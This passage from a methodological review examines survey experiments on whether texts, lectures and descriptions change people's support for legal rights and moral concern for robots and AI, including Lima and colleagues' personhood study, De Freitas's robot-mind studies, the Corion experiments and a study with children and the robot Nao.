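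Each extra item between the two measurements was associated with a smaller effect, by about 1.4% of the average. That result is uncertain because the intervening items were often other experiments that also asked questions twice, and most people finished the whole survey in five to ten minutes.

There is only weak evidence that a wish to be consistent explains the shrinkage. After the three experiments with separate treated and control groups, participants who had answered twice reported whether their views had changed. About 30% had given a different answer the second time, and half of them said their views had stayed about the same. Asking first shrank effects by 54% among people who judged their own change correctly and by only 2% among those who didn't, as expected if people have to remember their first answer to stick to it. However, treated participants misjudged their change more often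 than control participants (34% against 29%), so sorting people by accuracy partly undoes the random assignment. Jordan and colleagues therefore call the result suggestive.

They still recommend asking first in most cases, and they support this with a simulation that assumes a true effect of 0.20 standard deviations and a first measurement that shrinks the estimate by 20% and halves its standard error.

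| Participants | Design | Chance of a significant result | Average distance from the true effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 400 | After-only | 52% | 0.079 |
| About 400 | With first measurement | 89% | 0.052 |
| About 1,600 | After-only | 98% | 0.040 |
| About 1,600 | With first measurement | almost 100% | 0.041 |

With 400 people, the biased design is closer to the truth on average, because chance errors in the after-only design are larger than the bias. With 1,600 people, it no longer has this advantage. A researcher who expects a strong effect, can recruit a large sample and wants to know the exact size of the effect is therefore better off measuring only afterwards. Jordan and colleagues make another exception for very sensitive topics, where people may feel more pressure to give a particular answer. The later journal version, *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure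 Experiments in Survey Research*, endorses repeated measurement in "many" applications, whereas the 2025 paper endorsed it in "most".

None of the six experiments concerned AI. Most people already have views on welfare or foreign aid when they take a survey, but some participants may never have considered whether a robot can own property. Answering a pretest question might commit them to an opinion they had only just formed, or make them read the cards more attentively, so the 20% figure may not apply to robot rights.

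### The Solomon four-group design

A researcher can test for this distortion within the study itself. *Can Research Assessments Themselves Cause Bias in Behaviour Change Trials?*, a systematic review, describes the Solomon four-group design, in which researchers assign people at random both to the treatment or control condition and to having a first measurement or not. Everyone answers at the end. Extended to this design, the invented example might look like this:

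| Group | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| Cards, asked first | −0.70 | −0.30 |
| Gardening text, asked first | −0.70 | −0.55 |
| Cards, asked only afterwards | not measured | −0.39 |
| Gardening text, asked only afterwards | not measured | −0.70 |

Comparing the two gardening groups isolates the effect of answering the question twice. As *Promoting coping competence for psychological stressors in nursing training* explains, neither group receives the treatment, so a difference between them reflects practice or memory. Here the difference is 0.15, which accounts for the control group's entire rise. The cards' effect is 0.25 among people whom the researcher asked first and −0.39 − (−0.70) = 0.31 among those asked only afterward. In this example, asking first made the cards look about a fifth less effective than they are for people who were not asked first.

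The design also suits short online material. In *Awareness, Understanding and HIV Stigma in Response to Undetectable = Untransmittable Messages*, researchers in the United Kingdom gave people one of two messages about HIV transmission, one worded in terms of protection and the other in terms of risk, and questioned only some of them beforehand. This version of the design lets researchers test whether answering a first questionnaire changes the difference between the two messages' effects. Because no group went without a message, it can't establish whether either message is better than none.

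The main weakness of the Solomon design is that it needs a very large sample to detect a modest distortion. If the true effect is 0.30 standard deviations and asking the attitude questions beforehand shrinks it by a fifth, the researcher has to detect a difference of 0.06 between two effects. Doing so with 80% power takes about 6,600 people in each of the four groups, even when the first and second answers correlate at 0.7. Many Solomon studies are far smaller. *Sports App Involvement and Core Literacy in Physical Education and Health* recruited 120 university students and had final answers from 107, in groups of 25 to 29. With groups of that size, a researcher could reliably detect only a distortion of close to one standard deviation.

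The groups without a first measurement also give less precise estimates. At r = 0.7, a Solomon experiment needs about a third more participants than a controlled before-and-after experiment to estimate the cards' effect equally well, assuming that the researcher can combine the estimates from both halves. Combining them whenever a test finds no significant distortion is risky, because a small study will rarely detect a distortion that exists. Liu and Zhang found that the equivalent practice in experiments where everyone sees both materials typically produces confidence intervals that contain the true effect less often than they should, and the same reasoning applies here. It is safer to report the two separate estimates alongside the combined one.

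## Texts about legal personhood: the 2020 experiment on eleven rights

In 2020, Lima and colleagues tested whether explaining existing law could change people's views on robot rights. Each of 1,270 US residents rated eleven statements about rights for robots or AI, read one of four short texts about legal personhood, and then rated statements about the same eleven rights again. Average support rose after all four texts, and the largest increase was about three times the smallest. Because every participant read something about legal personhood, the experiment provides much better evidence about which text worked best than about how well any of them worked.

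### How the experiment ran

The researchers recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. They titled the task "What Do You Think About Robots and AI?" and opened it to US workers who had completed at least 500 tasks and had an approval rate above 95%. Almost three-quarters of the participants were between 25 and 49 years old, and two-thirds had been to college or university. Liberals (48%) outnumbered conservatives (28%).

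Lima and colleagues chose eleven rights that scholars had proposed for machines, that companies or other non-human entities already had, or that related directly to AI. Four matter mainly in courts and business: suing and being sued, holding assets, entering contracts, and copyright. Four concern a place in society: free speech, a nationality, pay, and a free choice of occupation. The researchers included pay and occupation because robots are often compared to slaves, who had neither. The last three are privacy, life, and protection from cruel treatment. The researchers called privacy and life provocations, because a right to privacy would conflict with demands for transparent AI, and a right to life would conflict with the owner's ability to switch the machine off.

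Participants rated the statements in random order on the five-point scale from −2 to 2. They then read the six to nine cards of their text, spending at least four seconds on each card and an average of about 97.5 seconds in total. Next, they answered a question about the main point, and anyone who got it wrong had to reread the cards until they answered correctly. Participants then rated the rights a second time and answered questions about their age, politics and general feelings about robots. Half finished the survey in under six minutes.

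Answers to the question after the cards show that participants had taken in the main point, at least briefly. They don't show whether the point was new to them, because the researchers never asked beforehand who or what participants thought could hold rights.

### The four texts

All four texts drew on the work of the legal scholar Robert van den Hoven van Genderen, who describes legal personhood as an elastic concept that legal systems extend when doing so is useful. Lima and colleagues designed each text to address a different misunderstanding.

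The "normative" text corrected the idea that there is an accepted test for being a legal person. It listed different scholars' proposed sets of requirements and ended with the statement that there was no clear consensus.

The "descriptive" text dealt with the belief that only humans and other natural entities can be legal persons. It explained legal personhood and stated that being human is not a requirement.

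The "non-human" text dealt with the same belief through examples, including companies and the Whanganui River.

The "human" text gave examples of people with fewer rights than others: women and slaves in the past, and children today. A reader might conclude that someone can have some rights without having others, and that societies change who gets them. But all the examples were human, so the text didn't answer the objection that robots are not.

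No group read an argument against robot rights. Lima and colleagues acknowledge this gap and call for studies of texts about the dangers of granting such rights. Without such studies, it is not known whether a minute and a half of reading could have moved the same people as far in the other direction.

### Which text changed answers most

The table shows the average change across all eleven rights. Lima and colleagues do not report this average for the descriptive text, but their other averages imply that it was about 0.27.

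| Text | Participants | Average change (scale points) | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-human | 306 | 0.408 | 0.440 |
| Descriptive | 296 | about 0.27 | 0.278 |
| Normative | 286 | 0.135 | 0.143 |
| Human | 382 | 0.128 | 0.127 |

A change of 0.408 equals about two in five answers moving up one step, say from "somewhat disagree" to "neither agree nor disagree", with the rest unchanged. For the human text, the equivalent is about one answer in eight. The researchers treated a g of 0.3 as the threshold for a moderate effect, and only the non-human text passed it overall.

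Because the experiment had no untreated group, it is impossible to tell how much of each change the reading caused. The normative and human texts have little in common, yet the changes after them were almost identical. The same pattern would appear if neither text had any effect and answers drifted up by about 0.13 points the second time participants were asked.

The strongest evidence is therefore the contrast between the texts, which the researchers assigned at random. Scores rose by 0.408 points after the non-human text and by 0.128 after the human text, a difference of 0.28 points, and any drift that both groups shared cancels out. Chance is an unlikely explanation. If people's changes varied about as much as their answers did, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.95 points, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 0.14 to 0.42.

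The contrast understates the effect of the non-human text if reading about slavery and women's rights also made people a little friendlier to robot rights. It overstates the effect if some readers became more hostile because they resented the comparison with robots.

The group sizes are a reason for some caution about the random assignment. Equal odds would have put about 318 people in each group, and sizes ranging as widely as 286 to 382 would occur by chance less than once in a thousand experiments. The software may have used unequal odds, or the researchers' exclusion rules may have removed more people from some groups than from others. If the exclusions were uneven, the four groups might no longer have been comparable.

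### Which rights moved

| Right | Average before | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| To hold assets | −0.98 | −0.66 | 0.32 |
| To life | −0.96 | −0.67 | 0.30 |
| To a nationality | −0.81 | −0.51 | 0.29 |
| To payment for work | −0.80 | −0.51 | 0.29 |
| To enter contracts | −0.86 | −0.57 | 0.29 |
| To sue and be sued | −0.83 | −0.55 | 0.28 |
| To freedom of speech | −0.39 | −0.18 | 0.21 |
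| To choose an occupation | −0.74 | −0.54 | 0.20 |
| To privacy | −0.58 | −0.41 | 0.17 |
| To copyright | −0.39 | −0.25 | 0.14 |
| Against cruel treatment | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.04 |

Averaged over all four texts, opinion changed most on assets. This was also true among readers of the descriptive text, with a change of 0.341. Among readers of the non-human text, opinion changed most on suing (0.598), followed by contracts (0.582) and assets (0.546). The normative text had its largest effect on the right to life (0.274). The last result deserves little weight, because one of the eleven rights had to rank first and the researchers tested 44 combinations of text and right.

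No right's average rating crossed from opposition to support. Copyright came closest, reaching −0.026 in the group that read the non-human text. Lima and colleagues describe the outcome as a shift to a more neutral stance, and the averages are consistent with that description. For nine of the ten rights that participants opposed at first, the average moved between 27% and 37% of the way to the midpoint of the scale, a surprisingly narrow range. For free speech, it moved a little over half the way.

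That pattern fits the idea that the texts weakened people's objections without giving them a reason to be in favour. Someone who had thought "robots can't own things, they aren't people" would have lost an argument and might have moved to "neither agree nor disagree". But people who tire of a questionnaire, or feel less sure of themselves the second time, may also pick the middle option more often, which would produce much the same pattern by pulling every average towards zero. This can't be the whole explanation unless some texts left people more tired or less sure than others, because otherwise the four texts would have given more similar results. Comparing the share of middle answers before and after reading wouldn't separate the two explanations, since it would rise under both. Only a comparison with a group that answered twice without reading about legal personhood could separate them.

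Lima and colleagues also report that 16.61% of those who had opposed robot rights on average supported them on average afterwards. This figure can include people whose answers barely changed. With eleven statements, raising one answer by one step raises a person's average by 0.09, so a participant who started at −0.09 would be counted after raising two answers by one step each. The researchers give no matching figure for supporters who became opponents, and some people would have switched in each direction merely by answering inconsistently.

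### The exception: protection from cruelty

None of the texts significantly changed support for protecting robots and AI from cruel treatment. Lima and colleagues suggest that support was already positive and so had little room to rise, but the average was 0.17 on a scale that goes up to 2. Support could have risen by 1.8 points, far more than any text raised it for any right.

A likelier explanation is that the cards had no bearing on cruelty. Learning that a company can own a building removes one objection to letting a robot own one. But nobody protects companies from cruelty, so the example gives no reason to protect robots from it. People who support this protection because cruelty to robots may spread to humans, as Darling fears, don't need robots to be legal persons.

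Of the eleven statements, the one about cruelty probably comes nearest to moral concern for the machine, so it is the most relevant to moral status. Responses to it hardly changed, but those on the right to life changed by 0.30 points, so the effect was not confined to commercial law.

### Why the non-human examples worked best

Lima and colleagues suggest that the non-human text succeeded because readers applied the precedent, reasoning that if a river can have rights, so might a machine. They think the human text failed because participants saw no connection between the past treatment of women or slaves and the present position of robots.

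The second explanation, which gives the text less credit, is that participants may have recognised words from the cards or treated the question partly as a test of what they had just read. The cards named suing and making contracts as rights that companies have, and the survey then asked about both.

The published averages allow a rough test. If the overlap explained all of the non-human text's advantage, that text should have had no advantage on rights it didn't mention. Combining the results for each text with those for each right gives the following averages.

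| Rights | Change after the non-human text | Average change after the other three texts |
|---|---|---|
| Suing and contracts | 0.59 | 0.19 |
| The other nine | 0.37 | 0.17 |

The advantage of the non-human text was about 0.40 points for the two rights it named and 0.20 for the other nine. Naming those two rights therefore seems to have doubled the advantage on them, but the text also did better on rights that the researchers do not list among those it introduced. Opinion on assets moved nearly as much as opinion on suing, perhaps because readers who know that people can sue a company assume it has money. With assets also excluded, the advantage on the remaining eight rights is still about 0.19.

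After the other three texts, opinion on suing and contracts moved about as much as opinion on the other nine rights, so opinion on those two wasn't simply easier to shift.

The comparison with the human text is poor evidence for the first explanation because the two texts differ in so many ways. One is about business and rivers, and the other is about slavery. The descriptive text is a closer comparison, since it corrected the same mistake without relying on examples, and it produced about 0.14 points less change. This difference doesn't establish that examples persuade better than general statements, because the researchers wrote only one text of each kind, and their examples might have been clearer, longer or better illustrated than their general statements. Testing whether examples persuade better would take several texts of each kind, along with questions about rights that none of them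 mentions.

Both explanations assume that many participants began with a false belief about the law. A survey from the following year suggests that only about half did. In *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence*, 54% of US respondents accepted or leaned towards the view that corporations include at least some persons. The figure was also 54% for the environment, but only 33% for sentient AI. The survey asked for opinions rather than knowledge of the law, so it is only a rough guide to how many participants held the false belief. If about half of the 2020 participants already accepted corporate personhood, the non-human text may have taught them little and changed the views of the rest considerably.

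Since 54% of respondents accepted corporations as persons and 33% accepted sentient AI as persons, at least 21% must have accepted corporations but not sentient AI. These people already held the belief that the cards were supposed to teach, but it had not led them to accept sentient AI as persons.

Research on how people think about companies may help explain why. According to Ethical Systems' *Corporations Are More Insect than Person*, the psychologists Nina Strohminger and Matthew Jordan found that people grant a corporation more personhood when it shows more human qualities, and that they use human-like criteria, such as having a mind, to judge what rights and responsibilities it should have. If so, a card about corporate law may prompt people to ask whether a robot resembles a person at least as much as a company does, rather than teach them that humanity is irrelevant. The Whanganui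 River fits this account badly, because few people would say that it has a mind. Giving the river and the companies to separate groups, which Lima and colleagues did not do, could help test the account.

### Who changed most

Before reading, participants over 34 scored at least 0.28 points lower than younger ones, and conservatives scored at least 0.21 points lower than liberals and moderates. The average change after reading, across all four texts, was 0.23 points, about the size of the difference between political groups. The gaps did not narrow after reading, when they were at least 0.34 points for age and 0.26 for politics.

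Women's attitudes changed slightly more than men's, by 0.08 points. Whether participants read about robots or AI programs made no overall difference, although they were somewhat more willing to let AI programs sue and be sued (g = 0.183 before reading and 0.117 after). Calling the machine "fully autonomous" was associated with a somewhat larger change.

Lima and colleagues report that people with warmer feelings about robots changed their views more. They take this to mean that a friendly attitude at the start made the cards more effective. However, they measured these feelings at the end of the survey. The cards could have both warmed some people towards robots and raised their ratings of robot rights, which would produce the same correlation.

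Participants whose support rose had spent 6.49 seconds longer on the cards than the others. Careful reading may have made the cards more persuasive, or open-minded people may read more slowly. The texts also varied in length, from six to nine cards. If the non-human text was one of the longer ones, its readers would have taken more time and changed their views more even if slower reading had no effect on anyone's support.

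### The second sample

MTurk workers do not represent the US population, so the researchers repeated the study with 164 US residents whom the survey firm Qualtrics recruited to match the population's distribution by gender, age and region. They compared only the general pattern of the two sets of answers because they had to redesign the survey for a different platform and the cards looked different.

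Before the cards, the eleven rights had a very similar order of popularity in the two samples, with a rank correlation of 0.855 (1 would mean an identical order). After the cards, the correlation was 0.664, a weaker but still clear resemblance, though it is based on only eleven rights.

Lima and colleagues also calculated the overlap between the two samples' answers to each statement. For assets before the cards, it was 0.749, so about a quarter of the answers in one sample would have to change to match the other. For cruelty, it was 0.881. Chance differences in a sample of 164 explain part of these gaps. Still, a mismatch of up to a quarter is not small compared with the average change, which could come from fewer than one in four answers moving by a single step.

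The second sample provides very little evidence on whether the texts work on the general public. The researchers don't report how much its members changed their answers or which text did best. The sample was also too small to settle either question. An even split would have put 41 people in each group. With groups of that size, a difference would have to be about 0.44 standard deviations or more to have an 80% chance of being detected, even if first and second answers correlated at 0.7. In the main sample, the non-human and human texts differed by 0.31.

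*The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2021), a larger survey with the same lead author, supports the figures for starting opinion. The researchers surveyed 3,315 US workers on MTurk and asked those assigned to judge a machine whether it should be able to hold assets. The average was −0.96 on a five-point scale, almost the same as the −0.98 of the year before. These participants read no text about legal personhood first, so the survey did not test whether such texts change opinion.

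The survey also casts doubt on whether a text might persuade people by arguing that a machine needs assets so that courts can fine it. Participants wanted to punish AI and robots that caused harm, but those who wanted this more were barely more willing to let the machine own anything (a correlation of 0.11). Most of them apparently did not connect punishment with ownership, or did not find the argument convincing.

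### A study from before chatbots

Lima and colleagues ran their experiment more than two years before ChatGPT made conversation with AI common. Their example of a language model was GPT-2, which OpenAI had at first withheld for fear of misuse, and they described artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the broad abilities of a person, as nowhere close. Most participants had probably never had a long conversation with a machine, and "AI programs" may have made them think of a voice assistant or a film villain. The researchers recommended repeating such a study as the technology advances.

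The argument in the non-human text has also entered public debate. Brakel's *Should AIs be people too?* (2026) opens with the legal personhood of the Dutch East India Company and reports that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, set out a plan for "non-human corporations" in the *Financial Times* in June 2026. Since 2022, legislators in several US states have proposed bills to rule out personhood for AI. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* argues against these bills, partly on the ground that a legislature can't resolve a scientific dispute about machine consciousness.

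A card about corporate personhood might have a smaller effect today than in 2020, though this is a guess. It might have seemed like an interesting fact then, whereas someone reading it now may recognise an advocate's argument and already have an answer to it. Americans have also come to see AI as more of a threat since 2021, according to the Sentience Institute's surveys. But people who use AI every day might equally find the comparison with a company easier to take seriously.

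A policy paper, *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024), cites the experiment as preliminary evidence that information can raise support for the moral consideration of AI, and recommends that governments and nonprofits base public opinion campaigns on it. The claim about moral consideration goes beyond the data, since most of the eleven items concern legal powers and responses to the one about cruelty did not change. The paper suggests that campaigns may have to wait for signs such as 45% of experts believing that some current AI is conscious, although by then public opinion may have hardened. It also calls for attempts to replicate the findings.

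No one appears to have published such a replication as of December 2026. The nearest studies change both the material and the questions. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, participants read descriptions of one AI's capacities. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), participants answered questions before and after reading briefing packets, much as in 2020. But the packets varied in how human they made AI sound, and the questions covered topics such as responsibility for harm, job losses and safety testing. Neither study tested whether facts about companies and rivers make people more willing to give rights to machines.

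## Lectures and descriptions about whether machines can have minds

Lima and colleagues' cards explained who can hold legal rights, but not whether a machine could think or feel. Yet many people seem to treat robots differently from humans because they believe robots have no inner life. In *Anti-Robot Speciesism*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2025) interviewed people about imaginary robots indistinguishable from humans. Most participants still preferred humans, and many eventually cited biology, believing that living things have qualities robots lack, such as consciousness, a soul or empathy.

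Making a robot seem more human does little to change the belief that it lacks a mind. In one of the researchers' experiments, participants rated consciousness and soul on a scale from 0 to 10. A visibly artificial robot averaged 0.90, a supposed robot that looked exactly like a woman averaged 1.68, and the same woman averaged 8.60 when participants knew she was human. An intervention can instead address the belief directly, by arguing that machines can have minds or by telling participants that a particular machine has one.

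### A professor argues for or against robot minds

In their fourth study, De Freitas and colleagues randomly assigned 200 Prolific participants to watch a video of a professor arguing either that robots could have conscious minds in the same way as humans or that they could not. The arguments came from the philosophical dispute between physicalists and dualists. Physicalists hold that the mind consists of physical processes in the brain, which a machine could in principle reproduce, while dualists hold that the mind has a non-material part that no machine could copy.

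Participants then wrote about why the arguments in their video were probably true. Psychologists use this "saying-is-believing" technique to strengthen attitude change. Next, participants rated how strongly they believed that robots could eventually have conscious minds. They also saw a picture of Erica, a humanoid robot, and read that businesses were starting to employ such robots. Finally, they answered questions about robots like Erica and chose which of two organisations would receive a one-dollar donation from the researchers.

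The table gives the averages on scales from 0 to 10. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two videos had the same effect.

| Measure | "No mind" video | "Mind" video | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that robots could have conscious minds | 3.02 | 6.36 | < .001 |
| Comfort in a shop with robot staff | 3.88 | 5.11 | .002 |
| Comfort in a restaurant with robot staff | 3.71 | 5.19 | < .001 |
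| Interest in the robot as a companion | 1.87 | 3.50 | < .001 |
| Robot blurs the line between humans and machines | 4.08 | 5.06 | .016 |
| Robot threatens human safety | 4.33 | 4.21 | .767 |
| Robot threatens human jobs | 6.35 | 6.09 | .526 |
| Chose the pro-robot organisation | 40% | 50% | .201 |

The two groups' beliefs about robot minds differed by a third of the scale. Participants who heard the case for robot minds were also roughly half a standard deviation more comfortable with robots, even though they felt more strongly that robots blurred the line between humans and machines. The difference in donations, the only behavioral measure, could easily be due to chance.

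De Freitas and colleagues conclude that convincing people that robots could have minds improves their attitudes toward robots. But the experiment had no neutral group, so the "no mind" video may have lowered comfort instead. Participants found the "no mind" video more convincing than the "mind" video (6.82 versus 5.82). The researchers argue that this made an effect harder to find, because a weaker "mind" video had less chance of working. This supports their claim that the videos had different effects, but the "no mind" video could still have caused most of the difference.

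National opinion gives a rough idea of how a neutral group might have answered. In the AIMS survey of late 2024, more US adults thought sentient AI was possible than impossible, and many were unsure. Those answers are consistent with a neutral average between 3.02 and 6.36, which would mean that both videos changed people's views. The questions and samples differ too much to estimate the size of either change.

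The writing exercise also makes the result harder to interpret. Participants rated their belief after writing a defence of it at the researchers' request, so some may have answered to stay consistent with what they had written or to please the researchers. A lecture without this exercise might change beliefs less.

Comfort also doesn't measure people's views about moral status. Someone may like the idea of a conscious robot shop assistant because it would understand customers better, without caring about its interests. Someone else may become less comfortable in the shop after concluding that its staff could suffer and cannot leave. The researchers did not ask participants whether harming a robot would be wrong. The pro-robot organisation was called the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Robots, but the researchers described it as advancing the development of human-like robots,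 and the alternative, the Center for the Study of Existential Risk, as working to prevent it. Participants' choice between them may therefore have reflected enthusiasm for technology more than concern about cruelty.

Participants also never rated the mind of Erica, the robot in the picture. They could have left the lecture believing that robots might eventually have conscious minds without believing that Erica has one.

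### Robots sent to die in mines

De Freitas and colleagues did measure moral concern in their sixth study, which they preregistered, meaning they published their plan before collecting data. They recruited 600 people and analysed answers from the 519 who passed a comprehension check. All participants read about a near-future robot that was indistinguishable from humans "both physically and mentally", and watched a video in which an AI-generated avatar played the robot.

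One group learned nothing more. Another read that the robots' parts gradually wear out until they die. A third read that people send the robots to work in places too dangerous for humans, such as radioactive mines, where radiation damage kills the robots early. Participants then rated the robot's capacity to understand harm to itself and their moral concern for it, both from 0 to 100. One moral concern item stated that it would be wrong to harm the robot intentionally when this could be avoided.

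| Description | Understanding of harm | Moral concern |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable from humans | 47.21 | 51.14 |
| Also wears out and dies | 48.58 | 49.49 |
| Also dies from hazardous work | 40.05 | 35.32 |

Compared with the basic description, mentioning hazardous work lowered the understanding of harm that people attributed to the robot by 0.25 standard deviations and lowered moral concern by 0.57. Mentioning only death made no significant difference.

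The researchers attribute the result to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with one's behaviour. Earlier research found that people rated kangaroos as less able to suffer when researchers labelled them as food animals. Similarly, participants may have found it easier to accept the mines if they believed the robots did not understand what was happening to them.

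This explanation covers only part of the fall in moral concern. In the researchers' statistical model, lower perceived understanding accounted for 4.17 of the 15.82 points separating the hazardous-work group from the basic group, or about a quarter. Some participants may have thought that it is better to send a robot into a radioactive mine than a person. The questions about understanding and moral concern appeared on the same page, so a participant who had decided that the robots didn't matter may have rated their understanding lower to match.

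A few sentences about a robot's job can therefore change people's moral concern for it considerably. Researchers comparing two texts about machine minds should give the machine the same job in both. Otherwise, a difference caused by the job may look like an effect of the argument.

### Describing one AI as autonomous, sentient, both or neither

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* provides better evidence about moral views, from four experiments on the fictional assistant Corion. The researchers preregistered all four and analysed answers from 2,702 US adults on Prolific. They described Corion as autonomous or not in the first experiment (254 people) and as sentient or not in the second (256 people). In the third (741 people) and fourth (1,451 people), they described it as autonomous, sentient, both or neither.

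Each description had seven statements and a short example about a cool breeze. The autonomous Corion switched themselves on when the breeze came and decided to read about wind instead of doing calculations. The sentient Corion felt intense pleasure and stayed content long afterwards. The opposite descriptions listed what Corion could not do or feel. All participants then read about a workday in which Corion's boss blamed Corion for a mistake and demanded overtime after Corion's colleagues had stopped working.

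Participants believed what they read, at least about Corion. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated Corion's sentience at 69 on average after the sentient description and 6 after the non-sentient one. They then answered questions about robots and AI in general:

- *Moral treatment* was an average of six items, such as "Robots/AIs deserve to be treated with respect."
- *Scope of justice* was an average of three items about whether considerations such as fairness apply to AI.
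- *Perceived harm* was an average of three items about AI harming people, including future generations.
- *Support for bans* was an average of three items about prohibiting advanced AI developments, including sentience.

The table shows effects in standard deviations. The published article gives these for the first two experiments, but the rest are approximate conversions from its test statistics. "N.s." means not significant at the 5% level, and "near 0" means smaller than 0.07 in either direction and not significant.

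| Description and experiment | Moral treatment | Scope of justice | Perceived harm | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous, first | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.12 (n.s.) |
| Autonomous, third | 0.22 | 0.14 (n.s.) | 0.24 | near 0 |
| Autonomous, fourth | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.11 | near 0 |
| Sentient, second | 0.24 (n.s.) | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Sentient, third | 0.41 | 0.26 | near 0 | −0.15 |
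| Sentient, fourth | 0.28 | 0.24 | near 0 | near 0 |

Both descriptions raised moral consideration modestly but fairly consistently. The moral questions were about AI in general, so participants must have generalized some of their reaction to Corion, a fictional assistant. Questions about Corion alone might have produced larger effects.

Autonomy also made AI seem more threatening in all three experiments that varied it. Sentience did so only in the second experiment, which gave no information about autonomy. The researchers suggest that readers assumed a sentient machine would also act on its own. Readers made the reverse inference in the first experiment, which mentioned only autonomy. Describing Corion as autonomous raised its perceived sentience by 1.30 standard deviations. This effect shrank to about 0.25 when the text also stated whether Corion was sentient. A text about machine feelings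 may therefore raise fears of machine independence unless it also addresses autonomy.

The effects on support for bans were inconsistent. Describing Corion as sentient raised support in the second experiment, lowered it in the third and left it unchanged in the fourth, which was by far the largest. The third experiment took place after ChatGPT's release and explicitly labelled the descriptions "autonomy" and "sentience", and the researchers considered both as possible reasons for the reversal. The fourth dropped the labels. These results give no reason to expect that describing an AI as sentient will move policy views in a particular direction.

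In the fourth experiment, moral consideration was clearly lower when Corion was described as neither autonomous nor sentient, but it was not significantly higher when Corion had both capacities than when it had one. Sentience therefore seems to have mattered mainly when Corion lacked autonomy, and the table's figures average this larger effect with the much smaller one when it was autonomous. No group read a neutral description, so describing Corion as lacking both capacities may have lowered concern as much as the other descriptions raised it.

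The researchers pooled their results and found average effects of 0.92 standard deviations for sentience and 0.72 for autonomy. These averages cover all seven outcomes, including ratings of Corion's autonomy, sentience and mind. Participants who had just read that Corion could feel naturally rated its feelings much higher. For the two moral outcomes alone, the averages weighted by sample size are about 0.28 for sentience and 0.22 for autonomy, less than a third of the pooled figures.

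### Supposing that an AI is sentient and learning that one could be

The Corion texts stipulated sentience, so participants had no reason to doubt that Corion felt the breeze. A participant could rate Corion as highly sentient and remain certain that no actual machine will ever feel anything. The professor's lectures, by contrast, were meant to change what participants believed about real machines.

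Stipulating that a machine is sentient tests whether people think sentience matters morally. A lecture must first convince people that machines could be sentient, and that belief must then change their moral views. If a study measures only moral views and finds no change, the researcher can't tell whether participants rejected the argument or accepted it but thought it morally irrelevant.

The published results allow a rough estimate of how much a lecture could change moral consideration. In the second Corion experiment, a 63-point difference in perceived sentience came with a difference of about 0.25 standard deviations in moral consideration. The professor's videos produced a difference in belief of about 33 points when converted to the same 100-point scale. If moral consideration rises in proportion to belief, the lectures would produce a difference of about 0.13 standard deviations. An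 experiment that measured attitudes only after the lecture would need around 900 people per group to detect this reliably, compared with the roughly 100 who watched each video.

Even that may be optimistic, because learning that a machine could be conscious some day gives people less reason to change how they treat machines now than learning that a machine feels pleasure today. But the moral effect of a lecture might last longer, because participants can't dismiss its subject as fiction.

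Readers may also doubt what a description stipulates. In the hazardous-work study, participants who were told only that a robot was mentally indistinguishable from humans still rated its understanding of harm at 47 out of 100. The text never mentioned feelings or consciousness, and its examples concerned the robot's behaviour, such as passing as human in long conversations. Corion's description named particular emotions, which made it harder for readers to decide that the machine was only imitating emotions.

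"Sentience" may also mean more to participants than the capacity for good and bad experiences. When the Corion researchers asked 100 people in a pilot study to rank capacities associated with the word, the results included free will, self-awareness and human-like intelligence. The sentient Corion also had "unlimited sensing capacities". These additional capacities could account for some of the effect on moral views.

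### Telling children what a robot lacks

Other researchers have tried to make people see less mind in machines, often to prevent children from being misled. *Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities* (van Straten, Peter and colleagues, 2020) studied 144 Dutch children aged eight and nine. Each child spent about 12 minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot that chatted, told a story, danced and played a guessing game.

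An adult experimenter interrupted 14 times. For half the children, chosen at random, she explained what the robot lacked. When Nao mentioned people being happy after winning a match, for example, she said that robots are made of plastic and wires and can't be happy or sad. She also turned Nao to face the wrong way and pointed out that it carried on without noticing. The other children heard remarks of the same length about unrelated subjects, such as soccer and fairy tales. Nao said the same things to both groups.

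A different adult then interviewed the children. The standardised differences in the table follow from the published averages and standard deviations.

| Measure | Unrelated remarks | Told what Nao lacks | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nao can think, choose and have emotions (1 to 5) | 3.53 | 1.60 | 2.98 |
| Nao is alive (1 to 5) | 2.95 | 1.79 | 1.35 |
| Nao is like a human (1) or a machine (9) | 5.03 | 6.00 | 0.57 |
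| Trust in Nao (1 to 5) | 4.33 | 3.89 | 0.58 |
| Closeness to Nao (1 to 5) | 3.89 | 3.75 | 0.19 (n.s.) |

The effect on mind attribution is very large, but the questions closely matched the lesson. The experimenter said that Nao couldn't think for itself, and the interviewer then asked the children whether it could. A child could repeat what an adult had just said without seeing the robot any differently. When the children placed Nao on a line between drawings of humans and a machine, the lesson shifted their placements by only one point, and the placements stayed near the middle.

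Closeness hardly changed. Van Straten and colleagues note that children of this age also grow attached to toys, imaginary companions and television characters, so friendship may not require a belief that the friend is alive. The interview didn't ask whether it would be wrong to hurt Nao, so it is unknown whether moral concern requires that belief. A child who has learned that Nao feels nothing might stop caring how it is treated or might still protect it as a friend.

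Earlier studies had found that information about a robot's machine nature made little difference. In one, children watched someone program a robot and still thought that it had feelings and free will. Van Straten and colleagues suggest that those lessons failed because they explained how robots work without addressing whether robots have minds. Children can accept both that people built a robot and that it thinks. The 2020 lesson, by contrast, taught that the robot lacked such mental capacities.

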